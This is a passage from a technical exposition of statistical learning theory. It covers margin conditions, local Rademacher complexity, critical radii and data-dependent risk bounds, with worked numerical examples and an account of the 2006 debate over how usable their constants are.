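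Ohn and Kim obtain the same constant, $16M^2$, when the reference is the regression function, in which case the last term is exactly zero and convexity is unnecessary. Massart obtains $8M^2$ by using the fact that the noise has mean zero at each input and variance at most $M^2$. Both constants require knowing $M$, and the largest response in the sample gives only a lower bound on it.

### Two constants

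Without convexity the condition can fail even in a class of two functions. Let $F$ contain only the constant predictions 0 and 1, let $Y$ be 1 with probability 0.495 and 0 otherwise, and use squared loss. The constant 0 has risk 0.495 and the constant 1 has risk 0.505, so $f_F=0$ and the constant 1 has excess risk 0.01. Its excess loss is $1-2Y$, which is always $\pm1$ and has variance 0.9999. The variance condition therefore holds only if $B$ is at least about 100.

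With $n=10{,}000$, the number of ones in the sample has mean 4,950 and standard deviation 50. ERM chooses the constant 1 if there are more than 5,000 ones, which happens with probability about 0.16, so the expected excess risk is about $0.16\times0.01=0.0016$. For general $n$, suppose $Y$ has mean $\frac12-\frac1{2\sqrt n}$. The probability of the wrong choice is still about 0.16, and the excess risk of that choice is $1/\sqrt n$. The expected excess risk is therefore about $0.16/\sqrt n$, which decreases more slowly than $1/n$ even though the class has only two members.

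Using a different method to choose between the two constants would not help. If the mean could be either 0.495 or 0.505, then at this sample size any method's probabilities of choosing wrongly in the two cases add up to at least about 0.32.

If the class is enlarged to all constants between 0 and 1, ERM returns the sample mean, whose expected excess risk over the best constant is $0.25/n=0.000025$, about 60 times smaller than with only two constants. In the class of two, the predictors 0 and 1 are almost equally good but far apart, and a much better predictor, 0.495, lies between them and outside the class. This cannot happen in a convex class. Localisation alone does not prevent it, because a ball around the constant 0 that contains every predictor with excess risk below 0.02 also contains the constant 1.

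### The margin condition in classification

Classifiers with the 0–1 loss never form a convex class, since the average of two classifiers is not a classifier. The variance condition then has to come from the distribution. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that $Y=1$ at input $x$. The best classifier of all, the Bayes classifier $f^*$, predicts 1 where $\eta(x)>\frac12$. A classifier $f$ loses something relative to $f^*$ only where the two disagree, and the expected loss there is $|2\eta(x)-1|$:

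$$R(f)-R(f^*)=\mathbb E\big[|2\eta(X)-1|\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\neq f^*(X)\}\big].$$

The excess loss is $+1$ or $-1$ on the region of disagreement and zero elsewhere, so its variance is at most the probability of disagreement.

The simplest margin condition requires $|2\eta(x)-1|\ge h$ at every input, for some $h>0$. The excess risk is then at least $h$ times the probability of disagreement, so the variance condition holds with $B=1/h$. The two constants, treated as classifiers, satisfy the margin condition with $h=0.01$. The course notes *Chapter 6 Fast rate under margin condition* contain a proof that with $M$ classifiers, one of them $f^*$, the excess risk of ERM is at most $4\log(M/\delta)/(hn)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $M=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=10{,}000$, this bound is 0.003 if $h=0.5$. If $h=0.01$, it is 0.15, which is useless because the wrong constant has an excess risk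 of only 0.01.

A weaker form of the condition, which lets $\eta$ cross $\frac12$, appeared earlier in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis* (Mammen and Tsybakov, 1999). The paper studies how to tell which of two densities an observation comes from, given a sample from each. It assumes that the region where the densities differ by at most $t$ has size at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. The exponent $\alpha$ is 1 if the difference crosses zero with a nonzero slope, and smaller if the difference is flatter at the boundary.

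In terms of $\eta$, the assumption is $\mathbb P(|2\eta(X)-1|\le t)\le Ct^\alpha$. Let $D$ be the probability that $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. At most $Ct^\alpha$ of this probability comes from points where $|2\eta-1|\le t$. Each unit of the remaining probability adds at least $t$ to the excess risk, so the excess risk is at least $t(D-Ct^\alpha)$. Choosing $t$ so that $Ct^\alpha=D/2$ shows that $D$ is at most a constant times the excess risk raised to the power $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This is the power form of the variance condition, with $\kappa=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

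Mammen and Tsybakov measured the richness of the class of candidate regions by an exponent $\rho$. The logarithm of the number of pairs of regions needed to bracket every candidate to within $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{-\rho}$. For $\rho<1$, they proved that the excess risk of ERM over the best rule of all is of order

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha+\alpha\rho)},$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller sample. The exponent exceeds one half for every $\alpha>0$. Convex regions in the unit square have $\rho=\frac12$, and with $\alpha=1$ the rate is $n^{-4/7}$, or 0.005 at $n=10{,}000$ if one ignores constants, against 0.01 for $1/\sqrt n$. For regions with sufficiently smooth boundaries they also proved that no method has a better rate. These results are asymptotic, and the constants depend on the unknown densities. But ERM itself uses neither $\alpha$ nor the constant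 $C$, so a user who cannot check the margin condition still benefits from it. Only the bound needs the values.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, worked out how the bound depends on $h$ for a class of VC dimension $V$ that contains $f^*$. Up to a universal constant, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac Vn}\ \text{ if } h\le\sqrt{\frac Vn},\qquad \frac{V}{nh}\Big(1+\log\frac{nh^2}{V}\Big)\ \text{ if } h>\sqrt{\frac Vn}.$$

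For $V=50$ and $n=10{,}000$ the threshold is 0.071. At $h=0.5$ the two formulas give 0.071 and 0.049, so the margin improves the bound only a little at this sample size. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$ they give 0.0071 and 0.00095. Massart and Nédélec proved a lower bound that matches except for the logarithm. For half-spaces the logarithm is also necessary, unless $h$ is close to 1.

An earlier bound by Devroye and Lugosi improves on $\sqrt{V/n}$ only when the risk of $f^*$ is small. If $\eta$ takes only the values 0.25 and 0.75, then $h=0.5$ and $f^*$ errs on a quarter of cases. The earlier bound is then still of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, while the margin bound is of order $1/n$. Inputs where $\eta$ is close to $\frac12$ therefore slow learning, but a moderate error rate by itself does not.

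### A concentration inequality that uses the variance

The argument for a finite class added up failure probabilities. An infinite class instead needs a version of Bernstein's inequality for a supremum, which Michel Talagrand proved in the 1990s. For a set $\mathcal H$ of functions of an observation, $Ph$ denotes the mean of $h$, $P_nh$ denotes its sample average, and $\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal H)$ denotes the Rademacher average with the members of $\mathcal H$ in place of the losses.

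In the 2005 paper on local complexities, Bartlett and colleagues put the inequality in the following form. If all members of $\mathcal H$ take values in $[a,b]$ and have variance at most $v^2$, then for any $\alpha>0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}(Ph-P_nh)\le2(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal H)+v\sqrt{\frac{2x}{n}}+(b-a)\Big(\frac13+\frac1\alpha\Big)\frac xn.$$

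McDiarmid's inequality has $(b-a)\sqrt{x/(2n)}$ in place of the last two terms of the new inequality. With $b-a=1$, $x=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.012. If the variance is at most 0.005 and $\alpha=1$, the two terms it replaces are 0.0017 and 0.0004.

Applying the inequality to all excess losses at once does not help, because some of them have a large variance. Applying it only to the excess losses of predictors near $f_F$ would avoid this, but that again requires knowing that $\hat f$ is one of those predictors.

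### Shrinking the ball in rounds

Ohn and Kim explain localisation as a sequence of rounds. Applying the inequality to the whole class bounds the excess risk of $\hat f$ by some $\delta_2$. Applying it again to only the predictors with excess risk at most $\delta_2$ gives a smaller bound $\delta_3$, and so on.

The running example shows how quickly this works. For least squares over a convex class that contains $f^*$, the basic inequality holds without its factor 2:

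$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2\le\mathrm{Opt}(\hat f).$$

This is because the fitted values are the point of the class nearest to the responses, so the residuals cannot point from $\hat f$ towards any other member. Over linear functions within distance $r$ of $f^*$, the optimism is on average at most $r\sqrt{d/n}=0.071\,r$. If we replace the random supremum by this average and start from $r=1$, the squared error is at most 0.071 after one round. Then $r$ is at most 0.27, and the next round lowers the bound on the squared error to $0.27\times0.071=0.019$. The following rounds give 0.0097, 0.0070 and 0.0059, and the sequence converges to 0.005.

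In a proof, each round has its own probability of failure, and these probabilities add up, which is why the final theorem of Ohn and Kim has an extra factor of $\log n$.

### Peeling, the star hull and sub-root functions

Another method handles all distances at once. Let $T(g)$ be an upper bound on the variance of an excess loss $g$, with $T(g)\le B\,Pg$, and fix a radius $r$ and some $\lambda>1$. Peeling cuts the class into slices. The central slice contains the excess losses with $T(g)\le r^2$, and the $k$th outer slice, for $k=1,2,\dots$, contains those with $T(g)$ between $r^2\lambda^{k-1}$ and $r^2\lambda^k$. After the functions in the $k$th outer slice are divided by $\lambda^k$, every function has variance at most $r^2$, and the concentration inequality applies to all of them together.

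Suppose it shows that no rescaled function has a mean exceeding its sample average by more than $r^2/(\lambda BK)$, for some $K>1$. For an unscaled function in the central slice, the gap is then at most that amount. For a function in the $k$th outer slice, the gap is at most $\lambda^kr^2/(\lambda BK)$. Since $\lambda^{k-1}r^2<T(g)\le B\,Pg$, this is less than $Pg/K$, and rearranging gives

$$Pg\le\frac{K}{K-1}P_ng.$$

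The ERM has $P_ng\le0$, while every function in an outer slice has $P_ng>0$. The ERM therefore cannot be in an outer slice, so its excess risk is at most $r^2/(\lambda BK)$.

How small $r$ can be depends on the Rademacher average of the rescaled class, to which every slice contributes. The argument requires the local complexity to grow no faster than the radius. A function $\phi$ of the radius is sub-root if it is nonnegative and nondecreasing and $\phi(r)/r$ is nonincreasing. It is called sub-root because, as a function of the squared radius, it grows no faster than a square root. If a sub-root function bounds $B$ times the Rademacher average of the functions with $T(g)\le r^2$, the contributions of successive slices shrink geometrically. With $\lambda=4$ their total is at most $5\phi(r)/B$.

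A local Rademacher average need not be sub-root. In a class with gaps, it can jump when the radius reaches a distant predictor, as it does for the two constants. Replacing the class with its star hull around zero fills the gaps. The star hull consists of all functions $\alpha g$ with $g$ in the class and $0\le\alpha\le1$. If $g$ is in the star hull and has radius $r'$, then for any $r<r'$ the function $(r/r')g$ is also in it and has radius at most $r$. The average over the smaller ball is therefore at least $r/r'$ times the average over the larger one, which is the sub-root property. Bartlett and colleagues note that filling the gaps raises the covering numbers only moderately.

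The star hull also makes most of the peeling unnecessary. The rescaled functions all belong to the part of the star hull with $T\le r^2$, so there is no need to sum over slices.

### The critical radius and the 2005 theorem

A sub-root function that is not identically zero satisfies $\phi(r_*)=r_*^2$ for exactly one positive $r_*$, the critical radius. For larger radii $\phi(r)$ is below $r^2$, so deviations are too small for a distant predictor to beat $f_F$. Theorem 3.3 of the 2005 paper gives the result. Let the functions $g$ in a class $\mathcal G$ take values in $[a,b]$, with $\mathrm{Var}(g)\le T(g)\le B\,Pg$, and let $\phi$ be sub-root with

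$$\phi(r)\ge B\,\mathrm{Rad}_n\{g\in\mathcal G:T(g)\le r^2\}\quad\text{for } r\ge r_*.$$

Then for every $K>1$ and $x>0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, all $g$ in $\mathcal G$ satisfy

$$Pg\le\frac{K}{K-1}P_ng+\frac{704K}{B}r_*^2+\frac{x\big(11(b-a)+26BK\big)}{n}.$$

If $T(\alpha g)\le\alpha^2T(g)$ and $\phi$ bounds the local complexity of the star hull, the constants 704 and 26 drop to 6 and 5. Most of the difference between 704 and 6 comes from the slices' factor of 5, which enters the proof squared, and from $\lambda=4$, which enters once. The theorem measures the radius as a standard deviation of the excess loss, and dividing $r_*^2$ by $B$ gives a risk.

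The theorem covers any class that satisfies the condition. If $\mathcal G$ consists of the excess losses over $f_F$, the ERM has $P_ng\le0$, so the first term can be dropped and $K$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, which gives an exact oracle inequality. If the training routine stops within $\rho$ of the minimum, then $P_ng\le\rho$ and the choice $K=2$ adds $2\rho$ to the bound. Massart and Nédélec have a theorem of the same form for the excess over the best possible predictor. Their bound also contains $2\rho$, along with twice the approximation error, so it is inexact, but only mildly, because the factor of 2 does not multiply the noise.

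The constants are by-products of these proofs, and a bounded version of the running example shows their effect. In this version $d=50$ and $n=10{,}000$ as before, the inputs are random, and the responses and predictions lie in $[-1,1]$, so that $B=16$. The squared loss has slope at most 4 on this range. With $T(g_f)=16\,\mathbb E(f-f_F)^2$, the local complexity of the predictors is at most $\frac r4\sqrt{d/n}$, and that of the losses is at most four times this. Multiplying by $B$ gives $\phi(r)=16r\sqrt{d/n}$, so $r_*^2=256\,d/n=1.28$. The bound on the excess risk is at least $704\times1.28/16=56$, although no excess risk here can exceed 4. The sample would have to be about 14 times larger for the bound to fall below 4. If the star hull had the same local complexity as the class, the factor 6 would give 0.48, and the last term would add 0.05 at $x=3$. For comparison, the excess risk of least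 squares with noise variance 1 is 0.005.

### Critical radii from a priori information

To compute a critical radius without data, one bounds the local complexity using known facts about the class.

For the running example in fixed design, the local complexity with the actual noise is $r\,\mathbb E\|\Pi w\|/\sqrt n\approx r\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. Setting this equal to $r^2$ gives

$$r_*^2=\frac{\sigma^2d}{n}=0.005,$$

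which is the exact excess risk. Unlike the complexity of the whole class, the critical radius stays the same if one restricts the class to a larger or smaller ball, provided that the ball is larger than $r_*$ and $f^*$ is well inside. For random design, a bound in the 2005 paper for classes with only $d$ nonzero directions gives $2d/n=0.01$ for the Rademacher version.

For a VC class, Bartlett and colleagues apply the theorem to the 0–1 losses themselves, without subtracting the loss of a reference. A variable with values 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so $B=1$ and no margin condition is necessary. Haussler's bound on the covering numbers extends to the star hull with other constants, so the entropy integral up to $r$ instead of 1 is of order $r\sqrt{V\log(1/r)}$. Solving $r\sqrt{V\log(1/r)/n}=r^2$ gives a squared radius of order $V\log(n/V)/n$, and this is their Corollary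 3.7. With probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, every classifier satisfies

$$R(f)\le\frac{K}{K-1}R_n(f)+cK\Big(\frac{V\log(n/V)}{n}+\frac xn\Big)$$

for a universal constant $c$. For $V=50$ and $n=10{,}000$ the main remainder term is 0.026 without its constant, against $\sqrt{V/n}=0.071$. But the training error now has a factor above 1, so the inequality gives the faster rate only for classifiers that make few errors on the sample. For a class whose best member errs on 20% of cases, the choice $K=2$ leaves a bound of about 0.4.

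For a smoothness class the entropy exponent $p$ replaces the dimension. If $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p<2$, the entropy integral up to $r$ is

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_0^r\varepsilon^{-p/2}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{r^{1-p/2}}{(1-p/2)\sqrt n}.$$

Setting this equal to $r^2$ gives a squared critical radius of order $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. For functions of one input with slopes at most 1, $p=1$ and the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, or 0.0022 at $n=10{,}000$. For functions with bounded second derivatives, $p=\frac12$ and the rate is $n^{-4/5}$, or 0.0006. The complexity of the whole class gave 0.01 in both cases.

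For $p>2$ most of the complexity comes from small, rapid variations that exist in every ball, so localisation does not improve the rate $n^{-1/p}$ by this argument. Mammen and Tsybakov had the same difficulty at $\rho=1$. This corresponds to $p=2$ because they measure distance by the probability of disagreement, which is the square of the distance used here. They conjectured that ERM over the full class is not optimal beyond this point, and they obtained the optimal rate by minimising over a finite net of regions.

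### What each calculation needed

The table lists what the user must supply for each calculation, with universal constants left out.

| Class | Facts about the class | Facts about the loss and distribution | Size of the bound | At $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed design | $d=50$, $f^*\in F$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma^2d/n$ | 0.005 |
| VC class, losses | $V=50$ | losses 0 or 1, hence $B=1$ | $\frac Vn\log\frac nV$ plus a multiple of the training error | 0.026 plus that multiple |
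| VC class, excess losses | $V=50$, $f^*\in F$ | margin $h=0.5$, hence $B=2$ | $\frac{V}{nh}\big(1+\log\frac{nh^2}{V}\big)$ | 0.049 |
| Slopes at most 1, one input | $p=1$, constant in the entropy bound, convexity | range $M$, hence slope $4M$ and $B=16M^2$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.0022 |

For squared loss, $M$ determines the loss range, the Lipschitz constant (the largest slope of the loss) and $B$. In classification, the first two are trivial, but $B$ requires the margin $h$. A sample cannot determine $h$, because $h$ depends on $\eta$ at every input, including inputs that are not in the sample.

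Localisation also requires a centre for the ball, which the global theory did not. Local complexity is measured over predictors near $f_F$, which is unknown. For linear functions the centre does not matter, because every ball of a given radius has the same complexity. In general, Massart's theorem requires the bound on local complexity to hold around every member of the class, so the least favourable centre determines the radius. The 2005 paper also has a version that centres the ball at the empirical minimiser and computes the complexity from the sample, but it still requires $B$ and the class. Offset complexity, a later tool, removes the explicit radius by subtracting a multiple of the squared distance inside the supremum.

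## Estimating local complexity from the sample, 2000 to 2006

The critical radii so far were computed from properties of the class, such as its dimension or entropy exponent. Computing one from data requires dealing with three unknowns in the definition of local complexity: the average over all possible samples, the true distances that define the ball, and the centre of the ball, which took the longest to replace.

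### Rounds computed from the data

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2008), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, first published in 2000, studied a case where the centre poses no difficulty. The responses are noiseless, so $y_i=f^*(x_i)$, and $f^*$ belongs to $F$. Predictions lie in $[0,1]$, the loss is the absolute error, and the learned predictor $\hat f$ fits the sample perfectly, so $R_n(\hat f)=0$.

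Let $s_0=1$, and let $s_{k+1}$ be the largest difference between risk and training error among the members of $F$ with risk at most $s_k$. Since $\hat f$ has zero training error, its risk is at most $s_1$, so the next round bounds it by $s_2$, and so on. The bound from each round of localisation holds with certainty, but computing the $s_k$ requires knowing the true risks.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko replaced them with a sequence that uses only the sample and one draw of random signs. It starts at $\bar s_0=1$ and continues with

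$$\bar s_{k+1}=a_1\sup_{f\in F:\,R_n(f)\le2\bar s_k}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\ell_i(f)\Big|+a_2\sqrt{\frac{2x\bar s_k}{n}}+a_3\frac{2x}{n},$$

or with 1 if this is larger than 1. The last two terms come from the concentration inequality. They need no variance condition, because the losses lie between 0 and 1. The supremum covers predictors with training error up to $2\bar s_k$ for a simple reason. If a predictor has risk at most $s$, and no such predictor's training error differs from its risk by more than $s$, then its training error is at most $2s$.

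With probability at least $1-2Ne^{-x}$, the risk of $\hat f$ is at most $\bar s_N$. About $\log_2\log_2(n/2x)$ rounds bring this bound within a constant factor of the critical level. For convex sets in the unit square and inputs whose density is bounded above and away from zero, the bound has the optimal rate $n^{-2/3}$, although the procedure uses neither the convexity nor the bounds on the density.

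So few rounds are enough because each one reduces the ratio of the current level to the critical level to its square root or less. In the running example, ten rounds bring the level within 1% of its limit. Bartlett and colleagues proved the square-root bound in 2005 for any sub-root function. They also separated the iteration from the probability statement, so extra rounds no longer add to the probability of failure.

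Koltchinskii and Panchenko's proof gives explicit constants. For one natural choice of the free parameters, they are $a_1=6$, $a_2\approx16$ and $a_3\approx303$. With $n=10{,}000$, four rounds and 95% confidence, the last two terms give a bound of 0.75 even if the Rademacher term is zero.

Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko removed the strong assumption of a perfect predictor in 2002, but their bound multiplies the training error by a constant, and their balls still contain the predictors with small loss rather than those close to the best one. If the best classifier errs on 20% of cases, a ball that contains it must allow a loss of 0.2, so it can also contain classifiers that disagree with the best one on 40% of cases.

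### A scale taken from the whole class

Lugosi and Wegkamp (2004), in *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties*, allowed noisy labels and computed the Rademacher average at a single scale. They kept only the classifiers that satisfy

$$R_n(f)\le16R_n(\hat f)+15\hat u,\qquad \hat u=\frac{16\,(4\log S+9\log n)}{n},$$

where $S$ is the number of label patterns that $F$ produces on the sample. (They worked with a list of classes, and this is the formula for the first.)

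The numbers 16 and 15 come from applying two bounds repeatedly. With high probability, every classifier's risk is at most twice its training error plus a term $u\le\hat u$, and its training error is at most twice its risk plus $u$. Applying these bounds to the best classifier $f_F$ and to $\hat f$ shows that the risk of $\hat f$ is at most $4R(f_F)+3u$. Any classifier with a risk that small has training error at most $8R(f_F)+7u$, which is at most $16R_n(\hat f)+15u$. The subclass therefore contains all such classifiers, including $\hat f$.

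The resulting excess risk over the best classifier in $F$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(f_F)\,\mathbb E\log S}{n}}+\frac{\mathbb E\log S}{n},$$

which is fast if the best classifier makes few errors. But if $\hat f$ errs on more than one sixteenth of the sample, the condition excludes nobody, and the local average is the global one at every sample size. Lugosi and Wegkamp chose 16 for convenience and note that any constant above 1 would work. A smaller constant would not cure the problem, since the ball would still have a radius that does not shrink to zero.

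The term $\hat u$ also depends on the complexity of the whole class. For VC dimension 50 and $n=10{,}000$, the largest possible $\log S$ is about 315, which gives $\hat u\approx2.1$, so every classifier again qualifies. If $\log S$ stays near its maximum, $15\hat u$ does not fall below 1 until $n$ reaches about 520,000.

### Why an empirical ball can replace the true one

Theorem 4.1 of the 2005 paper computes the local complexity at all radii and needs no count of patterns. Let the functions $g$ in a class $\mathcal G$ take values in $[-1,1]$ with $Pg^2\le B\,Pg$. Let $\hat\phi$ be a sub-root function with critical radius $\hat r$, such that for all $r\ge\hat r$

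$$\hat\phi(r)\ge c_1\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n\{g\in\mathrm{star}(\mathcal G):P_ng^2\le2r^2\}+\frac{c_2x}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{star}(\mathcal G)$ is the star hull around zero, $c_1=2\max(10,B)$ and $c_2=c_1+11$. Then for every $K>1$, with probability at least $1-3e^{-x}$, all $g$ in $\mathcal G$ satisfy

$$Pg\le\frac K{K-1}P_ng+\frac{6K}B\hat r^2+\frac{x(11+5BK)}n.$$

This result has the same form as the distribution-dependent theorem, but a user with an explicit class can compute $\hat r$ from the sample. Two facts justify the change. First, by concentration, the true Rademacher average is at most twice the empirical one plus $2x/n$, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$.

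The other fact concerns the ball. Bartlett and colleagues show that if

$$r^2\ge10\,\mathrm{Rad}_n\{g:Pg^2\le r^2\}+\frac{11x}n,$$

then with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$ every $g$ with $Pg^2\le r^2$ also has $P_ng^2\le2r^2$. To see why, apply the concentration inequality to the squares $g^2$. They lie in $[0,1]$ and have variance at most $r^2$. Squaring has slope at most 2 on $[-1,1]$, so the Rademacher average of the squares is at most twice that of the functions. The deviation of $P_ng^2$ from $Pg^2$ is then at most $5\,\mathrm{Rad}_n+r^2/2+16x/(3n)$, and the condition on $r$ makes this at most $r^2$.

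The condition on $r$ is itself a critical-radius inequality with larger constants. The two balls could differ badly if the class contained narrow spikes at the sample points, which have a tiny true norm and a large empirical one. The condition rules this out because spikes can match any pattern of signs, so such a class has a large Rademacher average even at small radii, and therefore a large critical radius.

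### What the estimate costs

Theorem 4.2 compares the estimate with the true value. Let $r_*$ be the critical radius of the true local Rademacher average of the star hull, and let $\hat r$ come from the formula above with equality and $c_2=13$. If $r_*^2$ is at least a constant times $x/n$, then with probability at least $1-4e^{-x}$

$$r_*^2\le\hat r^2\le9(1+c_1)^2\,r_*^2.$$

Since $c_1\ge20$, the factor is at least 3,969, or 63 on the radius itself. It does not depend on $n$, so it does not affect the rate, but it greatly weakens the numerical guarantee. If the true $r_*^2$ is 0.01, the theorem allows an estimate of almost 40, while no $Pg^2$ in this class can exceed 1.

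The factor does not appear in the bound of Theorem 4.1, which uses $\hat r^2$ directly, so the actual loss can be smaller than 3,969. Suppose that $B=1$, that the training error is zero, so that $K$ can be close to 1, and that the local average is $0.071\,r$ up to $r=1$, as for linear functions on 50 features. With the true local average, the main term of the bound would be $6\times0.005=0.03$. The estimate multiplies the local average by 20 and the radius of the ball by $\sqrt2$. Because the local average is linear in the radius, multiplying it by a constant multiplies the squared critical radius by the square of that constant, so the loss here is a factor of $2\times20^2=800$.

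At $n=10{,}000$ the inflated radius is so large that the ball contains the whole class. The computed $\hat r^2$ is then about 1.4 and the bound about 8.5. The bound falls below 1 only at about 240,000 observations. Half of the factor 20 comes from replacing the expected average with the empirical one, and the remaining 10 comes from comparing the two balls. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants.

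### Centring the ball at the empirical minimiser

The bound in Theorem 4.1 can be computed from the sample when it is applied to the losses themselves, where $B=1$ for any loss between 0 and 1. The resulting inequality is inexact because it multiplies the training error by $K/(K-1)$. An exact inequality requires the excess losses over $f_F$, which cannot be computed because $f_F$ is unknown.

Theorem 5.4 solves this by using $\hat f$ as the centre. It requires a convex class $F$ with values in $[-1,1]$, a loss in $[0,1]$ whose slope in the prediction is at most $L$, and a version of the variance condition, $\mathbb E(f-f_F)^2\le B\,\mathcal E(f)$, where $\mathcal E(f)$ is again the excess risk over $f_F$. Let $\hat r$ be the critical radius of

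$$\hat\phi(r)=c_1\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n\{f\in F:\|f-\hat f\|_n^2\le c_3r^2\}+\frac{c_2x}n,$$

with $c_1=2L\max(B,10L)$, $c_2=11L^2+c_1$ and $c_3=2824+4B(11L+27B)/c_2$. Then, with probability at least $1-4e^{-x}$,

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\le\frac{705}B\,\hat r^2+\frac{(11L+27B)x}n.$$

The value of $c_3$ comes from a bound on the distance between $\hat f$ and $f_F$. The distribution-dependent theorem and the variance condition bound the squared true distance by $705r^2$, up to terms in $x/n$. The squared distance on the sample is at most twice that. By the triangle inequality, a ball of squared radius $2r^2$ around $f_F$ then lies inside a ball of squared radius $2(2+1410)r^2=2824r^2$ around $\hat f$. Convexity makes the class star-shaped around each of its members, so $\hat\phi$ is sub-root although its centre is random. Unlike the ball of Lugosi and Wegkamp, the ball around $\hat f$ shrinks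 to a point as $r$ tends to zero, even if the best predictor has a large risk.

For squared loss with $|f(x)-y|\le1$, the conditions hold with $L=2$ and $B=1$, so $c_1=80$ and $c_2=124$. At $n=10{,}000$ and $x=3$, the term $c_2x/n$ alone makes $\hat r^2$ at least 0.037. The bound is then at least 26 for any class, although the excess risk here cannot exceed 1. If the functions in $F$ predict one value between 0 and 1 for each of the 50 groups in the running example, the bound falls below 1 only at about 25 billion observations. Bartlett and colleagues say the constant is 705 rather than 7 because they could not use the star-hull version of their theorem here.

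### Measuring the diameter instead of assuming $B$

Koltchinskii took a different route in 2006 and did not assume a variance condition. For a risk level $s$, let $F(s)$ contain the predictors with excess risk at most $s$. Let $D(s)$ be the diameter of this set, measured by the root mean square difference between losses, and let $\varphi_n(s)$ be the expected largest deviation $|(P_n-P)(\ell_f-\ell_g)|$ over pairs $f,g$ in $F(s)$, where $\ell_f$ is the loss of $f$. The bound on the excess risk is the smallest level above which

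$$2\Big(\varphi_n(s)+D(s)\sqrt{\frac xn}+\frac xn\Big)$$

stays below a fixed fraction of $s$. If the variance condition holds, $D(s)$ is of order $\sqrt{Bs}$ for small $s$, and the fast rate follows. If the condition fails, the diameter remains large and the bound is slow, but still valid.

In the class of two constants with risks 0.495 and 0.505, the losses always differ by 1, so $D(s)=1$ for every $s\ge0.01$. With $x=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, the middle term is 0.035, so the bound is at least that large. The middle term is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as it should be.

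To compute the bound, Koltchinskii replaces $F(s)$ with the set of predictors whose training error is within $s$ of the minimum, measures the diameter on the sample, and replaces the deviations with a Rademacher supremum. Above the critical level, the ratio of empirical to true excess risk is uniformly close to 1 with high probability. Every predictor with true excess risk at most $s$ then has empirical excess risk at most $1.5s$, and every predictor with empirical excess risk at most $s$ has true excess risk at most $2s$. The computed level is at least the true one and at most a similar quantity with larger constants. In the two-constant example, a user would see that the training errors are close and the diameter is 1, and would not need to know $B$. But the constants in the computed version are unspecified, so the theorem gives a rate and a procedure but no numerical bound.

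The diameter gives a loose bound when several predictors are equally good. In Koltchinskii's example, each input is a string of fair coin flips, and the loss of the $j$th predictor is the $j$th flip. Every predictor has risk one half, so ERM has no excess risk whichever it picks. Yet the diameter never shrinks, and for $N+1$ coins the bound is at least of order $\sqrt{(\log N)/n}$. Using the distance from each near-optimal predictor to the nearest better one instead gives a bound of order $1/n$. Koltchinskii could not estimate this distance from the data, because some of the equally good predictors have higher average loss on the sample by chance and are left out of the empirical near-minimisers.

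### How sharp the fixed point is

The *Annals of Statistics* published Koltchinskii's paper with comments by other statisticians. In one of these, *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2006) showed that a bound based on a critical radius does not always have the right order for the actual ERM.

In a star-shaped class of excess losses that satisfies the variance condition, let $\xi_n(s)$ be the expected largest amount by which the sample average of a member with true mean $s$ falls below $s$. Up to a term of order $1/n$, the fixed-point bound is the smallest $s$ with $\xi_n(s)\le s/4$. The expected lowest sample average among members with mean $s$ is $s-\xi_n(s)$. ERM minimises the sample average, so it picks a member whose true mean is near the $s$ that maximises $\xi_n(s)-s$. That $s$ can be much smaller than the fixed point.

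Bartlett and Mendelson constructed a class for which the gap between the fixed-point bound and the true excess risk is as wide as possible. For every sample, the class contains a function with mean $\frac14$ and sample average 0, and the fixed point is $\frac14$ at all large sample sizes. But with high probability ERM selects a function with mean about $1/n$, because some functions with means near $1/n$ have clearly negative sample averages. At $n=10{,}000$, if the sample is large enough for the theorem to apply, the bound is about 2,500 times the true excess risk.

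Bartlett and Mendelson report an example, from work with Petra Philips, showing that the sharper quantity cannot be estimated from the sample. Two classes can look identical on every finite sample although ERM has an excess risk of order $1/n$ in one and of constant order in the other. A bound computed only from the values of the functions on the sample must hold for both classes, so it cannot improve on the fixed point in general.

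Koltchinskii (2006), in *Rejoinder*, answered that such thin slices of the class offered little real advantage in the statistical applications at hand, and that the fixed-point definition was "much more practical" because it can be computed from the data. This is a strong argument when a bound has to produce a number. The example also shows that a large computed value may reflect either a hard problem or only a loose bound.

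### Objections to the constants

In another *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, Blanchard and Massart (2006) doubted that the estimated complexities were usable at all, because local Rademacher penalties always involve unknown constants. Either the theory gives values that are far too pessimistic, or the constants depend on the unknown distribution, for instance on the smallest value of the density of the inputs. They described this, "caricaturing a little", as "a beautiful, yet not very useful, theory". They also proved that simply holding out part of the data adapts to the noise condition without requiring that condition to be known in advance, which made the elaborate penalties harder to justify.

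Shen and Wang (2006), in another *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, worried that an upper bound could be far from the excess risk, particularly in small samples. They also questioned how often the variance condition helps. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use in classification, the power in the condition is essentially zero if the class is rich and no member separates the labels perfectly. If the logarithm of the covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the rate is about $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the power is. This happens, for example, for linear classifiers with many more variables than observations and a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients.

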